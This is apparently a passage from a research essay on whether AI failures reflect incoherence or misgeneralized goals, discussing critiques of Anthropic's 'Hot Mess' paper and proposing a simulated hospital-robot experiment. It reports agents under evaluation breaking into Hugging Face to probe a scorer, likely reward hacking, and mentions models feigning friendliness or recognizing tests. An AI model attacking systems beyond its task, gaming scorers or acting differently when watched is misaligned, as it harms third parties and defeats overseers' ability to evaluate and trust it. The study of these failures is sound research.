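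One of the paper's authors replied in the discussion that a deceptive model would consistently achieve an outcome its designers didn't want, so this would show up as bias. RobertM argued in a reply to another reader that such a model would look incoherent but friendly for as long as researchers were measuring it. The paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of the blog post were sloppy, and they revised the post. But they stood by the finding that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer.

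That finding has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can probably make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one. If so, longer reasoning would go with more varied answers because of how the questions work, regardless of the model. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

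A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the best argument for the study's relevance. If abilities generalize further than alignment, a system in a new situation can still pursue its goals competently and should gain little by varying its behavior, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore evidence against this asymmetry. Another reader objects that varied behavior is sometimes the best strategy, as it is in many games. The first commenter still considers the paper only "extremely weak evidence" about whether much more capable AI will be confused or scheming. That seems right, because the study's tasks have known answers and mostly resemble what the models trained on, and it didn't measure how bias and variance change under a deliberate distribution shift.

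### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, not to steal its answers.

The agents' behavior was hardly incoherent, since about 700 of them worked on the attack together. But their coordination doesn't show where their aim came from. Hägele and colleagues divide systematic error into the gap between a model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. If OpenAI's training rewarded only honest solutions, the agents could have learned to value the passing score that always came with them, which would be goal misgeneralization.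 If training instead rewarded passing scores however the agents got them, then the agents learned the goal they were trained on. Both kinds of training lead to an agent that focuses on the scorer.

The case is harder to interpret because many of the agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks, so they had no honest way to pass. Their designers would presumably have wanted them to stop and report the problem, but an agent that expects credit only for passing has little reason to do so. Not knowing the rules is a less likely explanation, because METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned task.

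The 700 agents also aren't 700 independent observations, because they exchanged ideas. Investigators would need the training history to separate the explanations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such misbehavior can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs. Investigators could also repeat the evaluation in a sealed environment with solvable tasks, or with full credit for reporting that a task is impossible. If the agents then stopped attacking the scorer, that would suggest the original task was more responsible for the behavior, but it wouldn't show what goals they had learned in training.

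### A test with separate measures

A better experiment would leave the world model and the goal equally uncertain in training, then change the conditions for both. For example, a simulated hospital robot could plan with a learned world model to bring each medicine to the patient named on the order. In training, every patient is in the room printed on the order, so the goal "deliver to the room" fits the data as well as "deliver to the patient". The elevator is never busy, so the robot could learn either that it always takes a minute or that it takes longer when people are waiting.

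The researchers would then move patients to other rooms in 10% of cases, then 25%, 50% and so on. Separately, they would make the elevator busy in the same proportions. They would take four measurements at each step.

| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Does it still predict well? | Compare its forecasts with what the simulator does, both for random actions and for the actions its planner prefers. |
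| Does it still plan well? | Supply correct forecasts and a fixed destination, and compare its route with the best one. |
| Does it still have the intended goal? | Let it choose between two deliveries with known results, one to the patient and one to the room on the order. |
| Can it still do the intended task? | Tell it plainly to find the patient, or tune it lightly, and see whether it succeeds. |

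If the robot predicts and plans well and can find patients when told to, but still chooses the room over the patient, its goal has misgeneralized. If it can't find patients even after instruction and light tuning, it lacks the skill. If it chooses the patient but arrives late because it misjudged the elevator, its world model has failed, but its goal has generalized correctly.

A robot might also choose correctly when asked directly and then go to the wrong place at the end of a long shift. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests repeating the relevant information just before the decision, to see whether the agent had lost track of it, and giving the agent an easy way to ask for more. Only failures that persist after both steps would count as possible faults in the agent's values. The essay predicts that few will, but nobody has yet run the test.

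The researchers could copy the changes from real hospital records instead of choosing their severity themselves. They should also train many robots from different random starting points, and repeat each case often enough to see whether a robot goes to the wrong room every time or only sometimes.

Running the whole series twice would test the argument that experience corrects beliefs but not goals. The robots would stop learning before the changes began in one run, and in the other they would keep learning from what they observed, with no further reward from the designers. If the argument is right, the forecasts about the elevator made by the robots that kept learning should become accurate again, but those robots should still choose wrongly between room and patient.

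Language-model agents would be harder to test this way because they have no separate component that holds the goal. Researchers could ask an agent for its forecasts and preferences, but it might recognize the test and give the answers they want. A better test would give the agent choices during ordinary work, without obvious signs that it is being tested.
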